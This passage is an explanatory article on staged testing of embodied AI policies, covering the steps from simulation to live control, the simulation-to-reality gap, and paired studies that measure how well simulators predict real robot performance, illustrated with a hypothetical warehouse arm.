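# From simulation to live operation: testing embodied AI systems before they are given control

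## What is being tested, and the steps from simulator to live control

In an embodied AI system, a learned model turns sensor readings into physical action. Common examples are warehouse robots, self-driving vehicles and drones. The system's *policy* is a function, usually a trained neural network, that takes in what the system observes (camera images, joint angles, the force on a gripper) and returns what the machine should do next. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) uses the standard notation, with π for the policy, s for a state or observation and a for an action. In the simplest case, a = π(s). The machine senses, the policy selects an action, and the motors carry it out. The cycle then repeats, often many times a second.

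Developers regularly replace policies because they have more data, a better training method or a new task. The *active version* is the one that currently controls the machine. The *candidate* is the new version, and its *activation* is the moment it is given control. Simulation is the cheapest way to find out how the candidate will behave before activation, but it differs from the world in its inputs, its physics, its timing and the behaviour of everything around the machine. The *distribution gap* is the difference between the situations and responses in a test and those in live operation. Most of the testing between simulation and activation aims to narrow that gap, or at least to measure it.

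### A warehouse arm

A hypothetical robot arm picks cartons from a shelf and sets them on a conveyor. In its active grasping skill, the arm first locates the carton in a camera image and moves its gripper into place. It then stops, takes a second image and corrects the gripper's position. The arm must complete this alignment check before it closes the gripper with moderate force and lifts the carton.

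The candidate is a faster version of the same skill. It skips the alignment check, and it grips harder so that a carton held slightly off-centre does not slip out. In simulation it moves more cartons per hour than the active version, and the warehouse wants to use it.

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Capability Evolution*, who propose a staged procedure for upgrading robot skills, list four kinds of failure that can follow when a new version goes straight into use. The arm could suffer all of them:

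- The rest of the software may call the new skill on outdated assumptions. Perhaps a planning program waits for an "aligned" signal that the candidate never sends.
- The machine's safety rules may not cover what the new skill does. Nobody needed a strict limit on grip force while the grip was gentle.
- Task success may improve while unsafe behaviour increases, with more cartons moved and more cartons crushed.
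- The system may lose its way of recovering. If the old abort routine used the pause for alignment as its safe moment to stop, that moment has gone.

### Why a wrong action costs more than in software

In a canary release, a web company sends a small share of its visitors to a new version of its site and routes them back to the old version if errors climb. Qin and colleagues conclude that this practice only partly carries over to robot upgrades. Two versions cannot drive an arm's single gripper at the same time. A warehouse with fifty arms could run the new version on just one of them, but the new version would have full control of that arm.

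The action also moves physical objects, so a bad grasp can damage a carton or shelf or hurt someone's hand, whereas a bad recommendation on a web page wastes a visitor's time. The operator can restore the old behaviour by reinstalling the previous version, but that won't repair a crushed carton. Each action also changes what the system observes next. If the gripper knocks a carton askew, the policy then has to handle it in that position, which may never have come up in training.

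Timing also matters more for embodied systems than for web pages, where a late response usually causes only a delay. Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026) point out in *AI Sandboxes* that even a correct action can destabilise a control loop if it arrives after its deadline.

### Open loop and closed loop

Because actions shape later observations, a great deal depends on whether a test lets them do so.

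In an *open-loop test*, the candidate's actions do not change what it observes next. For example, a tester might show the candidate a recording of a person driving down the middle of a lane, one image at a time, and compare the steering it proposes with the driver's. If the candidate steers slightly left, enough to shift the car by one centimetre per image, the next image still shows the car in the middle of the lane because it comes from the recording. After a hundred images, the tester has seen a one-centimetre error a hundred times and may reasonably call it small.

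In a *closed-loop test*, the candidate's actions change what it observes next, so the test can show whether the candidate corrects its own drift, which the open-loop test cannot. A simulator running the same candidate moves the car as the candidate steers and draws each new image from the car's new position. If the candidate never corrects itself, after a hundred images the car is a metre off-centre and perhaps partly in the next lane. If it steers back, the pull may be harmless.

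European law makes the same distinction. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of automated driving systems, defines open-loop testing as a virtual environment that does not respond to the actions of the system under test, and gives recorded traffic as its example. In closed-loop testing the environment does respond, as when simulated traffic reacts to the car. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the rules in March 2026 without changing either definition. Both definitions cover only virtual environments, but the distinction applies equally to a live machine. A shadow run, in which a candidate receives live inputs and proposes actions that nobody carries out, is also an open-loop test.

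Research on self-driving cars shows why the distinction matters. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, explains that an open-loop test scores a policy on situations an expert driver encountered, while a closed-loop test scores it on situations its own actions create. Open-loop scores also tend to penalize acceptable alternatives. If the recorded driver passed an obstacle on the left, a policy that would pass it safely on the right scores poorly. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds that open-loop tests cannot measure accumulating errors, interaction with other road users or the ability to recover, and treats their scores as auxiliary indicators. Earlier work reviewed in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) found that open-loop trajectory scores do not predict closed-loop performance. Newer open-loop scores that take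 safety into account seem to predict it better, according to *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, though some systems still rank differently in the two kinds of test.

Even so, how far a closed-loop result can be trusted depends on how the simulator models the car and everyone around it. *DriveE2E* (2025), which presents a driving benchmark, describes the trade-off between recorded traffic, which follows real paths but cannot react, and simulated traffic, which can react but may behave unstably or unrealistically. The benchmark combines simulated images for the car under test with recorded paths for everyone else. If the car under test brakes early, the car behind may continue along its recorded path and hit it.

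### What people mean by a sandbox

Researchers apply the word "sandbox" to simulators, digital twins and supervised trials. Singh and colleagues object that the shared name does little to help a reviewer judge the evidence, and five things are worth distinguishing.

A *simulator* is a program that imitates a world in which a machine can act. It makes closed-loop tests cheap and repeatable, but someone still has to show that the results hold outside the simulator.

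A *benchmark* is a fixed task, with fixed data, procedure and scoring, that people use to compare systems. It may run inside a simulator. A good score is evidence of how well a system does that task, but not of much else.

A *sandbox* is an isolated, instrumented test environment, usually a simulation, from which the candidate cannot affect live operation. A simulator without that isolation and instrumentation is not a sandbox. Singh and colleagues describe an example similar to the warehouse arm, in which a mobile robot's real controller works on a test stand with a simulated warehouse and a real gripper holding a contained load. A guarded cell and a separate network form the boundary. The experimenters vary where objects lie and inject delays, while instruments record forces and the time of each command. A safety relay trips if contact exceeds the permitted limit. The experimenters also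 record what the set-up leaves out, such as contact with a person. Singh and colleagues use the word "sandbox" more broadly, and would include a supervised real-world trial with a meaningful boundary and proper records.

A *digital twin* is a virtual representation of a particular machine or site, linked to the original by data. With a twin of the warehouse arm, an engineer could replay last night's work and ask what would have happened with a different grip. The data link can also give an attacker another way into the system.

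A *regulatory sandbox* is a legal arrangement. The EU's AI Act, quoted on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines it as a controlled framework that a public authority sets up so that a company can develop and test an innovative AI system for a limited time, under supervision and according to an agreed plan. The testing may take place in real-world conditions, so a robot in a regulatory sandbox may be out among people, which an isolated sandbox prevents. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) traces the AI version to the Commission's proposal of April 2021 and mentions similar schemes in financial technology, transport, energy and health. Both the company and the regulator may learn a good deal from taking part, but Singh and colleagues warn against mistaking participation for technical validation.

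### The usual order of stages

Published lists of stages differ. Singh and colleagues list offline benchmarks and simulation, then tests with real software and hardware, then a supervised field trial, but no shadow run. Qin and colleagues include a shadow run but no separate hardware stage. The two lists together suggest the following order.

1. **Isolated simulation.** The candidate acts in a simulated world. This exposes errors that build up over many steps, which a test on recorded data misses.
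2. **Software in the loop.** Testers connect the software that will run on the machine to the simulated world. This exposes faults where programs meet, such as the planner that waits for a missing "aligned" signal.
3. **Hardware in the loop.** Testers connect real devices, such as the arm's controller or its gripper, to the simulation. This exposes real timing and real responses to faults, and from here on a test can break something.
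4. **Shadow run.** The candidate receives live inputs beside the active version or a human operator, and testers record its proposals without carrying them out. This exposes its choices in situations that actually occur.
5. **Limited activation.** The candidate takes control under restrictions, such as few machines, low speed, a small area or a human supervisor. This exposes what its own actions do in the world.
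6. **Full activation with monitoring.** The restrictions go, and operators keep watching. This exposes rare events and slow changes, such as a supplier's switch to thinner cardboard. *Rollback*, the return of control to the previous version, has to remain possible.

Projects implement these stages differently. Documentation from NVIDIA, which sells the tools used, describes a closed-loop software test in a virtual warehouse of 20 by 20 metres, with a forklift, computer-controlled workers and simulated camera feeds. The test runs the production versions of the perception and safety programs. *ZEST* (2026), which presents a method for teaching robots athletic movements, describes first checking each policy in a simulator that mirrors the robot's own software. The policy is then installed on the robot through the same automated process, so that errors in manual set-up are not mistaken for faults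 in the policy.

In *From Festival Video to the Stage* (2026), researchers taught a humanoid robot to dance and tested each version in simulation before trying it on the robot. A crane protected the robot on its first attempt, and it danced on open floor only after a clean protected run. Each version differed from its parent by one intended change, which makes a new fault easier to trace. But the floor, the operator and the session also varied between versions, so the researchers do not claim to have measured how large an effect each change had.

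A later stage does not replace an earlier one. Singh and colleagues point out that testers cannot find a software race (a fault that depends on which of two processes finishes first) in a field trial if nobody logged it, or learn how fast a physical relay responds from a simulation, however often they repeat it. A week of careful work on the real shelf would be poor evidence about a fault in the warehouse arm that appears only when two messages arrive in the wrong order, whereas a simulator could produce that order on demand.

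Staged testing is becoming a regulatory requirement as well as good practice. *Physical AI* (2026), on robots that handle objects, recommends that high-risk tasks start in simulation, with hardware in the loop or in a restricted workspace, and that developers expand physical operation gradually and keep earlier versions for rollback. For road vehicles, Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. Manufacturers must show that their test environments, including virtual tools, meet strict credibility criteria. UN News (2026) reports that they must also keep monitoring performance once the vehicles are on the road.

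## Why results in a simulator differ from results in the world

Suppose the candidate for the warehouse arm lifts 96 of every 100 cartons in simulation. That figure is an average over the simulated cartons, camera images, motor responses and people. These are different at the real shelf, so the success rate may differ even though the candidate's code is the same.

### What a test fixes

Every test sets probabilities for how a run starts, what the sensors read, how objects and motors respond to an action, how long everything takes, and how other people and machines behave. For example, one carton in twenty might lie on its side, and a command might take between 10 and 15 milliseconds to reach the motor. Together with the policy π, these probabilities determine how likely each possible run is.

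Write p_test(τ | π) for the probability of a run τ in the test, and R(τ) for its score, say 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The expected performance of the policy in the test is then

J_test(π) = Σ p_test(τ | π) · R(τ),

where the sum covers all possible runs. Replacing p_test with p_live, the probabilities in live operation, gives J_live(π). The distribution gap is the difference between the situations and responses behind p_test and those behind p_live. The *performance gap* is the resulting difference in score, |J_test(π) − J_live(π)|.

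Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey of how policies move from simulators to robots. The two main parts of their "reality gap" are the difference between the simulated and real next state after the same action, and the difference between the simulated and real sensor reading in the same state. They average both over situations from the real environment, so an error about something that never happens there does not count. The distribution gap is slightly broader because it also includes how often each starting situation occurs.

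A small performance gap does not prove that the distribution gap is small. Suppose the simulator makes cartons less slippery and camera images noisier than they really are. For the active version, these two errors may cancel, so that its simulated success rate matches its real success rate at the shelf. The candidate uses a single image and a harder grip, so the same errors affect it differently and may not cancel. The simulator can therefore mispredict the candidate's success rate even if it predicted the active version's accurately.

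A policy that tolerates a wide range of friction will perform about as well in a simulator with the wrong friction as in one with the right friction. Aljalbout and colleagues conclude that an exact copy of the world is neither achievable in practice nor necessary for a policy to transfer successfully.

### Fidelity, coverage and change

"The simulator was unrealistic" can describe three problems. The test may reproduce a situation badly (poor fidelity) or leave it out (missing coverage). It may also have been accurate and complete when it was run, but the world has changed since. Singh and colleagues also treat fidelity and coverage as separate assumptions, each of which needs support before a test result can justify a claim about deployment.

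If a simulator includes shrink-wrapped cartons in the right numbers but gives the plastic film the friction of bare cardboard, its only problem is poor fidelity. Simulating ten thousand more cartons would not fix this, because each one would have the same wrong friction.

Missing coverage can be harder to notice, because every part of the simulation may be accurate. For example, a simulator might reproduce both glare and wet cardboard correctly, but the testers vary only one condition at a time. They run dry cartons in glare, then wet cartons in even light, and the candidate handles both. In the warehouse, low sun through the loading door falls on cartons that have just come in from the rain. The candidate mistakes the bright edge of a damp patch for the edge of the carton and misses its grip. The simulator would have reproduced this failure exactly if the testers had combined the two conditions.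 If 4 cartons in 100 arrive like that and the candidate drops them all, it succeeds every time in simulation but 96 times in 100 in the warehouse.

Testers can rarely try every combination of conditions, since ten factors with five settings each make nearly ten million combinations. Cabrero-Daniel and Mohamad (2025), in *Challenges of Virtual Validation and Verification for Automotive Functions*, report on a project whose partners tested five use cases physically and in simulation, with a Volvo XC90 as the test vehicle. In a closing workshop with seven participants and a survey with ten respondents, experts described a tendency to simulate every combination of inputs, which produced an overwhelming number of cases. There were so few physical runs per scenario that one respondent thought it difficult to draw statistical conclusions. Another said that the parties disagreed about which scenarios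 were most valuable. Stadler, Biffl and colleagues, in *Towards Unified Field-Testing and Monitoring for Safe and Secure Robotic Applications*, argue that simulation alone cannot cover all the scenarios a robot needs and that field tests have to supplement it. They use this argument to motivate a testing framework and do not measure how much simulation misses. They also concede that testers cannot always reproduce wind or light in the field.

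Simulator results can differ from real ones simply because something has changed since it was measured. Suppose an engineer measures the friction of a gripper's rubber pads in January and enters the right number in the simulator. By June the pads have worn smooth, and the number is wrong. A more careful model in January would not have helped unless it included a forecast of the wear. The remedy is to keep measuring after activation.

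A test can also include a situation more or less often than it occurs in the world. If the candidate lifts 99% of upright cartons and 70% of those lying on their side, it will lift about 98% of cartons in a test where one in twenty lies on its side, but about 93% on a shelf where one in five does. Testers can correct this by reweighting the results if they know the real proportions, but they cannot correct for a situation that the test never included.

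### Where the differences arise

For most of the mechanisms below, Aljalbout and colleagues describe the symptom a robot would show but do not give a measurement of its size. The mechanisms are well understood, but how much each one affects performance has to be measured for a particular machine and task.

**Sensing.** Some simulators draw images as if through an ideal pinhole camera, without lens flare or the skew that appears when a camera reads an image row by row while something moves. Simulators also often add random noise of a fixed size to the readings of depth sensors, which measure distance. On a real depth sensor, the noise varies with distance and surface, and an error in one reading may carry over to the next.

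Averaging sensor readings reduces error less when the errors share a cause, as they can outside the simulator. Suppose each distance reading is typically off by 4 millimetres. If the simulator treats the errors as independent, averaging four readings halves the typical error to 2 millimetres. If shiny film shifts all four real readings by 4 millimetres in the same direction, the average is still off by 4 millimetres. A policy that relies on averaging will therefore look steadier in the simulator than it is in the world.

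Participants in the Volvo project told Cabrero-Daniel and Mohamad that a physical sensor had been replicated inaccurately, and warned that sensor models may not match the hardware in all weather conditions. One thought that only the supplier could build a correct model, but suppliers are reluctant to reveal their sensors' limitations. Drift, weather and terrain also distorted some logs of real measurements, and sensor failures left gaps in others, so a mismatch between simulation and track did not always mean that the simulation was wrong. These accounts come from a small group of practitioners and do not show how much the sensor errors alone changed a vehicle's performance.

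Real surfaces deform under pressure, and objects in contact stick, slip and separate. Simulators usually approximate this with a few contact points or small springs, because a full calculation would take too long. Many also check for collisions only at intervals, using simplified shapes.

Contact is hard to simulate because a small error can reverse the outcome. A gripper with two flat pads holds a carton if twice the friction coefficient times the grip force exceeds the carton's weight. A 2-kilogram carton weighs about 20 newtons. With a grip force of 25 newtons and a simulated coefficient of 0.45, friction can support 22.5 newtons, so the grasp works every time in the simulator. If the real coefficient is 0.35, only 0.1 lower, friction can support just 17.5 newtons and the carton falls every time.

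Aljalbout and colleagues review several attempts to correct such errors with data from real robots. Ajay and colleagues, for example, trained a neural network to add the uncertainty of contact to a simulator that otherwise predicted a single outcome. Gruenstein and colleagues trained a network to model the friction and flexing that their equations left out.

Real motors lag behind their commands, but most simulators treat them as if they delivered the requested force at once. Real gears also have play, and the manufacturer's built-in software may smooth or limit commands in ways the policy's developers cannot inspect. On mobile robots, the battery's voltage drops under load, so the motor may deliver too little force when the policy commands a rapid movement.

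The effect of a delay grows with speed. If commands to the arm take effect 50 milliseconds late, a gripper moving at 0.2 metres per second is 1 centimetre from where the policy expects it. At 1 metre per second it is 5 centimetres away. This helps explain two findings in the survey by Aljalbout and colleagues. Slow movement transfers more reliably from simulator to robot, and in work by Zhang and colleagues, manipulation policies transferred more reliably with a faster low-level controller.

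Delay also affects measurements of the gap between simulated and real results. Participants in the Volvo project had trouble synchronising simulated and recorded data, especially where a signal triggered an actuator. If a car is travelling at 20 metres per second, a clock error of 50 milliseconds shifts its recorded position by a metre, which an engineer could easily mistake for a fault in the simulated brakes.

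The same failure on a real robot can have several causes. Singh and colleagues imagine a policy that passes a large set of simulated tests and then makes unsafe contact on a real robot. The simulation may have idealized how the gripper flexes, or its clock may have been too regular. An attacker may also have tampered with the policy so that it misbehaves when a certain object is in view. Testing each explanation requires different equipment and evidence, and observing the contact alone does not show which one is correct.

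**Other people and machines.** Programmers usually give simulated people set paths and a few basic reactions. A policy trained among them can come to depend on those reactions. If simulated workers always step back when the arm swings towards them, a fast swing saves time without any penalty in the simulator. A real worker may be looking the other way and not step back. Recorded traffic, as in *DriveE2E*, never reacts at all. There is less evidence here than for motors or cameras. Aljalbout and colleagues describe the mechanism but report no experiment that changes only the simulated people and measures the effect on a real robot.

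**Task context.** A simulated task often starts with each object reset to an exact position, and it may end when the program detects a collision that the real robot cannot sense. Real installations add things that the simulation lacks, such as virtual walls that stop the arm at the edge of its area. A policy trained without such walls may keep pushing against one.

Software can fail when its context changes, as the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket shows. Alderson and Doyle (2010), in *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures*, recount that code left over from Ariane 4 crashed the primary flight computer shortly after launch. The system switched to the backup, which had crashed moments earlier for the same reason. The rocket did not need the code during that phase of the flight. Ariane had no learned policy, but the same lesson applies to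 a robot skill moved to a new site, where its record at the old site may be weaker evidence than it seems.

### How small errors compound

A simulator may be very accurate at each step and still poorly predict the result of a long task. The following bound shows how large the error can be.

The *total variation distance* between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the chances they give to any one event. Suppose that, in every situation the machine could reach and for every action it could take there, the simulated response is within e of the real one by this measure. "Response" here means everything that follows from the action, including the next sensor reading. Suppose also that the simulated and live runs start from the same distribution of situations. Then over H steps the success rates can differ by at most

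1 − (1 − e)^H.

The proof pairs a simulated run with a live run that begins in the same situation. As long as their histories match, the policy receives the same observations in both and chooses the same action. If it chooses at random, both runs use the same random numbers. When two distributions are within e of each other, one outcome can be drawn from each so that the two match with probability at least 1 − e. This joint draw, called a *coupling*, makes the runs agree as often as possible without changing the probabilities of either one.

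The runs therefore stay identical through the first step with probability at least 1 − e, through two steps with probability at least (1 − e)², and through all H steps with probability at least (1 − e)^H. If they stay identical to the end, both succeed or both fail, so the probability that their outcomes differ is at most 1 − (1 − e)^H.

| Largest error per step (e) | 50 steps | 500 steps | 5,000 steps |
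|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.99 |

A robot arm that acts ten times a second takes 500 steps in 50 seconds. If the simulator's error is one part in a thousand per step, success rates in the simulator and in the world can differ by up to 39 percentage points over those 500 steps.

The bound can be reached. If the real carton has a one-in-a-thousand chance of slipping out for good at each step, and the simulated carton never does, the policy succeeds in every simulated run and in about 61% of live ones.

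As a forecast, though, the figure would usually be far too pessimistic. It assumes that every departure from the simulation ruins the task and that none can be corrected, whereas many make no difference and some help. If the arm notices and corrects 19 of every 20 slips, its live failure rate over 500 steps falls from 39% to about 2.5%. This matters for the warehouse candidate, which is faster because it skips a correction. The simulator's errors are the same for both versions, but the active version can use a second image to recover from some of them.

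Total variation can also be too strict. If a simulator without noise always puts the carton at 10.0 millimetres and the real arm always puts it at 10.1, the two distributions have no outcome in common. Their distance is then 1, the largest possible, so the bound places no limit on the difference in success, even though a tenth of a millimetre may never matter to the task. The bound is more informative when the responses are coarse events, such as whether the carton slips, than when they are exact positions.

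### Choosing the best scorer

Developers usually train many candidates in simulation, keep the one with the highest score and report that score. Because they chose the candidate for its high score, that score overestimates its performance.

Suppose twenty versions would all succeed 80% of the time on the real shelf, but their simulator scores are off by independent amounts that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. On average, the best score among the twenty will be nearly 86%, even though the version that earned it is no better than the others and only had the largest error in its favor. With a hundred versions, the best score would average between 87% and 88%.

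Some of this error is luck, because each version handled a limited number of simulated cartons. More runs with fresh random settings will remove that error, but not errors in the simulator itself. If simulated cartons are rigid, they can't be crushed, so a version that grips dangerously hard will do well no matter how many runs are made.

In practice, some versions are better than others, and a high score is still evidence of that. Suppose the true success rates also follow a bell curve, centred on 80% and with the same spread as the simulator's errors. A version that scores 88% then has an expected true rate of 84%, so half of its lead over the average is real. Picking the top scorer is still sensible, but its success rate on the shelf will probably be lower than its score.

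Training widens the gap between simulated and real results because it searches for whatever raises the simulated score. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a policy can perform very well in simulation by exploiting modelling errors and unusual cases that occur only in the simulator. Developers can get a fairer measure of performance from a test that was not used to train or select the policy, such as trials on the real robot. A second simulator with different physics may also help, though not with errors that both simulators share.

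### Reducing the gap in training

Roboticists have two common ways to make simulator-trained policies work on real machines.

*System identification* adjusts the simulator to match the real machine. Engineers record how the real arm moves, then choose values for properties such as mass, friction and delay that make the simulated arm move the same way. Some engineers repeat this after each round of real trials. Aljalbout and colleagues report that the method has helped with drones, legged robots and robot arms.

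Several wrong simulators may fit the same recordings. When the gripper trails its target by 1 centimetre at 0.2 metres per second, an engineer could reproduce the lag with either a delay of 50 milliseconds or a fixed position error of 1 centimetre. At 1 metre per second, the delay would produce an error of 5 centimetres, while the fixed error would still be 1 centimetre. If the active version always moved slowly, engineers cannot tell from its data which explanation is right, and the faster candidate's behaviour will depend on the answer. Adjusting parameters also helps little when the model has the wrong form, as when engineers represent a soft object as a rigid one.

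In *domain randomisation*, developers train the policy across many versions of the simulated world, deliberately varying the lighting, textures, weights, friction and delays, in the hope that the real world will resemble one version closely enough. They look for the policy π with the highest average J_ξ(π), where ξ is one setting of all the varied parameters. Akkaya and colleagues widened the parameter ranges automatically as the policy improved, and Tiboni and colleagues used recorded real data to choose them. Aljalbout and colleagues credit domain randomisation with some of the field's best-known results, including dexterous manipulation by a robot hand and drone racing at human-champion level.

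The method still covers only the properties that somebody thought to vary. A simulator with rigid cartons of many different weights contains no carton that crumples. An average score can also hide failures under particular conditions. A policy that always succeeds in 19 of 20 simulated worlds and always fails in the twentieth scores 95%, but it would probably fail in a real warehouse that resembles the twentieth.

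Neither randomising the simulated worlds nor system identification measures the remaining gap between simulated and real performance. A high score across randomised worlds is still a simulated score, and calculating the performance gap also requires J_live, which simulation cannot provide. A close match to the recordings used for system identification does not measure the gap either, because the engineer chose the parameters to produce that match. Aljalbout and colleagues recommend a procedure that ends with a real-world evaluation, after which developers adjust the simulator and retrain. Once developers have used a set of real trials to adjust the simulator, they need new trials to test its predictions. Researchers can then compare simulated and real scores across several policies, as correlation studies do.

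The simulator that trains the best policy may not be the most accurate one. Aljalbout and colleagues cite work by Guzman and colleagues, who tuned a controller by trying different physical parameters in simulation. Choosing parameters for the performance they produced worked better than planning with the most likely estimate of their true values. A policy's success on the real machine therefore does not show that its simulator is reliable for evaluating the next policy.

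### Doyle's catch

In their 2007 paper *Can Complexity Science Support the Engineering of Critical Network Infrastructures?*, David Alderson and the control engineer John Doyle observed that computer simulation had made it fairly easy to demonstrate almost anything under sufficiently ideal conditions. Real conditions are seldom ideal, so a system that works in a demonstration needs robustness to work in the world. The safety researcher David Woods later discussed this difficulty under the name "Doyle's catch".

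In their 2010 paper, Alderson and Doyle claim that making something function under ideal conditions usually takes only a small fraction of the complexity needed to make it function reliably. A building in a computer game has rooms and a pleasing shape, but it needs no insulation, drains or load-bearing walls. Someone who judged progress by how the rooms look would think the building was almost finished.

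They also insist that "robust" means little unless one names the system, the property that should hold and the disturbances it should withstand. "The arm is robust" could mean that it lifts cartons without damaging them when they lie up to 2 centimetres out of place, but the same arm may still fail in glare. The parts that provide robustness can also introduce weaknesses, as happened on Ariane 5, where the backup computer ran the same faulty code.

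Doyle's catch is a generalisation from engineering experience. It cannot be used to calculate how much harder the real task will be, and it is not an argument against simulation. Alderson and Doyle describe the Boeing 777 as remarkably robust, and its designers relied heavily on modelling and simulation alongside prototypes and tests. The champion-level racing drones also learned in simulators.

For the warehouse arm, this problem most directly affects the alignment check, which uses a second camera image. In a simulator where the first image is always good enough, the second adds time and never prevents a failure. A developer who selects for cartons per hour will eventually arrive at a version without the check, and the simulated results will support that decision.

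## Measuring how well a simulator predicts real performance

Testers have to run the same policies in a simulator and on a real machine, then compare the results, to find out how far to trust the simulator. This comparison measures *predictive validity*, which is how well results in the simulator forecast results in the real world. Predictive validity depends on the machine, the tasks and the policies as well as on the simulator, so the same simulator may forecast results well for slow grasps but badly for fast ones.

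A simulator can predict real performance in two senses. It may rank policies correctly, so that a candidate that beats the active version in simulation also beats it at the shelf. It may also predict success rates accurately, so that a policy that lifts 96 of every 100 simulated cartons lifts about 96 of every 100 real ones. The warehouse needs a correct ranking to choose between two versions, and an accurate success rate to decide whether the better one is good enough to use.

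A simulator can rank policies correctly without predicting their success rates accurately, and vice versa. If it underestimates every policy's success rate by ten percentage points, the ranking is right but every rate is wrong. If two policies succeed 81% and 83% of the time on the robot but 83% and 81% in simulation, both simulated rates are within two points of the real ones but the ranking is wrong.

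### Paired trials and three measures of agreement

In a *paired trial*, the same policy attempts the same task from matching starting positions, once on the robot and once in the simulator. Without matching, success rates might differ only because the real cartons were harder to lift. In 2024, Li and colleagues presented SIMPLER, a simulator for evaluating policies that run on real robot arms. Most later studies use its protocol or its measures.

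Testers choose several policies, often including partly trained ones, and a fixed list of starting positions. They run every policy from every position, both on the robot and in the simulator, and record a real success rate Rᵢ and a simulated success rate Sᵢ for each policy i. Three measures of agreement between the real and simulated rates are common.

*Pearson's r* measures how closely the points (Rᵢ, Sᵢ) follow a straight line. With R̄ and S̄ for the averages,

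r = Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)(Sᵢ − S̄) / √[Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)² · Σ(Sᵢ − S̄)²].

Pearson's r between simulated and real success rates equals 1 when the plotted points lie exactly on any rising line. If every simulated rate is half the real one, r is still 1, so a high r is no evidence that the simulated rates are accurate.

*Rank correlation* (usually Spearman's ρ) replaces each success rate with its rank and then calculates Pearson's r. It measures only order, so it treats a swap between two nearly equal policies the same as a swap between two very different ones.

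*Mean maximum rank violation*, or MMRV, takes the size of the mistake into account. Let Vᵢⱼ be the real margin |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| if the simulator puts policies i and j in the wrong order, and 0 otherwise. For each of the N policies, take the largest margin by which the simulator misorders it against any other, then average:

MMRV = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ Vᵢⱼ.

Suppose policies A, B and C have real success rates of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and simulated rates of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.2. Pearson's r is about 0.80, and the rank correlation is 0.5. The simulator misorders only A and B, whose real success rates differ by 0.2, so the largest rank violations are 0.2 for A, 0.2 for B and 0 for C, and the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) is about 0.13. Despite the r of 0.80, a developer who relied on this simulator would choose B, whose real success rate is 20 percentage points lower than A's.

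The choice of policies can raise or lower r with no change in the simulator. Suppose simulated success rates typically miss the real ones by 5 percentage points. Then r will be about 0.98 if the policies' real success rates have a standard deviation of 25 points, but about 0.71 if the standard deviation is only 5 points. Including half-trained policies widens the spread and so raises r, whereas a candidate and the version it would replace often have similar success rates.

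Noise in the real trials can make a simulator look less accurate than it is. If two policies truly succeed 70% and 80% of the time and each gets 20 real trials, the worse one will score higher about 18% of the time. A perfect simulator would then appear to have ranked them wrongly.

### What the paired studies found

Zhang, Sha and colleagues (2025) built a simulator from recordings of the real workspace (*Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions*). They scanned the scene with a phone and used Gaussian splatting to turn the scan into a cloud of small coloured blobs that a computer can draw from any angle. They corrected the colours to match the robot's cameras. For the physics, they modelled each object as a mesh of masses and springs and tuned the springs' stiffness until the simulated object moved like the real one in a video of a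 person handling it.

The robot's three tasks were packing a plush sloth into a box, threading a rope through a clip and pushing a T-shaped block into position. Zhang and colleagues tested four kinds of policy, all trained only on real data and each saved at several stages of training. They tested each saved version from 20 starting positions for the toy, 27 for the rope and 16 for the block. To reproduce a position on the real table, the operator laid the simulated scene over the live camera picture and moved the object until the two matched.

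They also repeated the comparison without the colour correction, without the tuned physics, and in IsaacLab, a general-purpose simulator from NVIDIA. IsaacLab has no result for the toy because it could not simulate the grasp stably. The values of Pearson's r are below.

| Simulator | Toy packing | Rope routing | Block pushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full version | 0.944 | 0.901 | 0.915 |
| Without colour correction | 0.805 | 0.714 | 0.529 |
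| Without tuned physics | 0.694 | 0.832 | 0.905 |
| IsaacLab | – | 0.237 | 0.649 |

Colour mattered far more than physics for the block, but less than physics for the toy. A developer therefore can't assume that a simulator's most visible flaw is the one that makes its predictions inaccurate. The full simulator was also useful for choosing when to stop training. For one policy on the toy task, both simulated and real success peaked after 5,000 training steps and had fallen sharply by 7,000.

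The full simulator still ranked some saved versions in the wrong order. On the rope task, its r was 0.90, but its MMRV was 0.174, which means that each saved version's worst misordering spanned 17 percentage points of real success on average. MMRV can also be misleadingly low. Zhang and colleagues point out that IsaacLab's value for the rope, 0.270, was as low as it was only because nearly every policy failed there, which left few chances to misorder them.

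*DREAM* (Sato, Matsushima and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest correlations, but from one of the smallest comparisons. The team reconstructed a workspace mainly to generate training data, and first checked the reconstruction with SIMPLER's paired protocol. Three policies each attempted two tasks, putting a block in a bowl and packing fruit on a plate, with 15 trials per policy and task. Pearson's r was 0.98 for the block and 0.99 for the fruit, and the MMRV was 0 for both.

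With only three policies, though, a simulator that ordered them at random would get the order right one time in six. Three points with no underlying relation would also give an r of 0.98 or more about 6% of the time. Simulated success was 7 to 14 percentage points below real success in five of the six comparisons and equal to it in the sixth. One trial in 15 is nearly 7 points, so each shortfall amounts to one or two trials. The consistent direction of the shortfalls is better evidence than their size that the simulator underestimates real success.

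*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) reports less favorable results from a broader comparison. It tested five vision-language-action models, which are policies that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. Each was run on nine tabletop tasks, in three existing simulators (VLA-Arena, SIMPLER and REALM) and on a real arm. The tests varied the lighting and image quality, the layout, the wording of the instruction, and the objects the robot handled. There were 11,800 simulated runs and 1,115 real ones, with 5 real runs for each combination of policy, task and kind of change.

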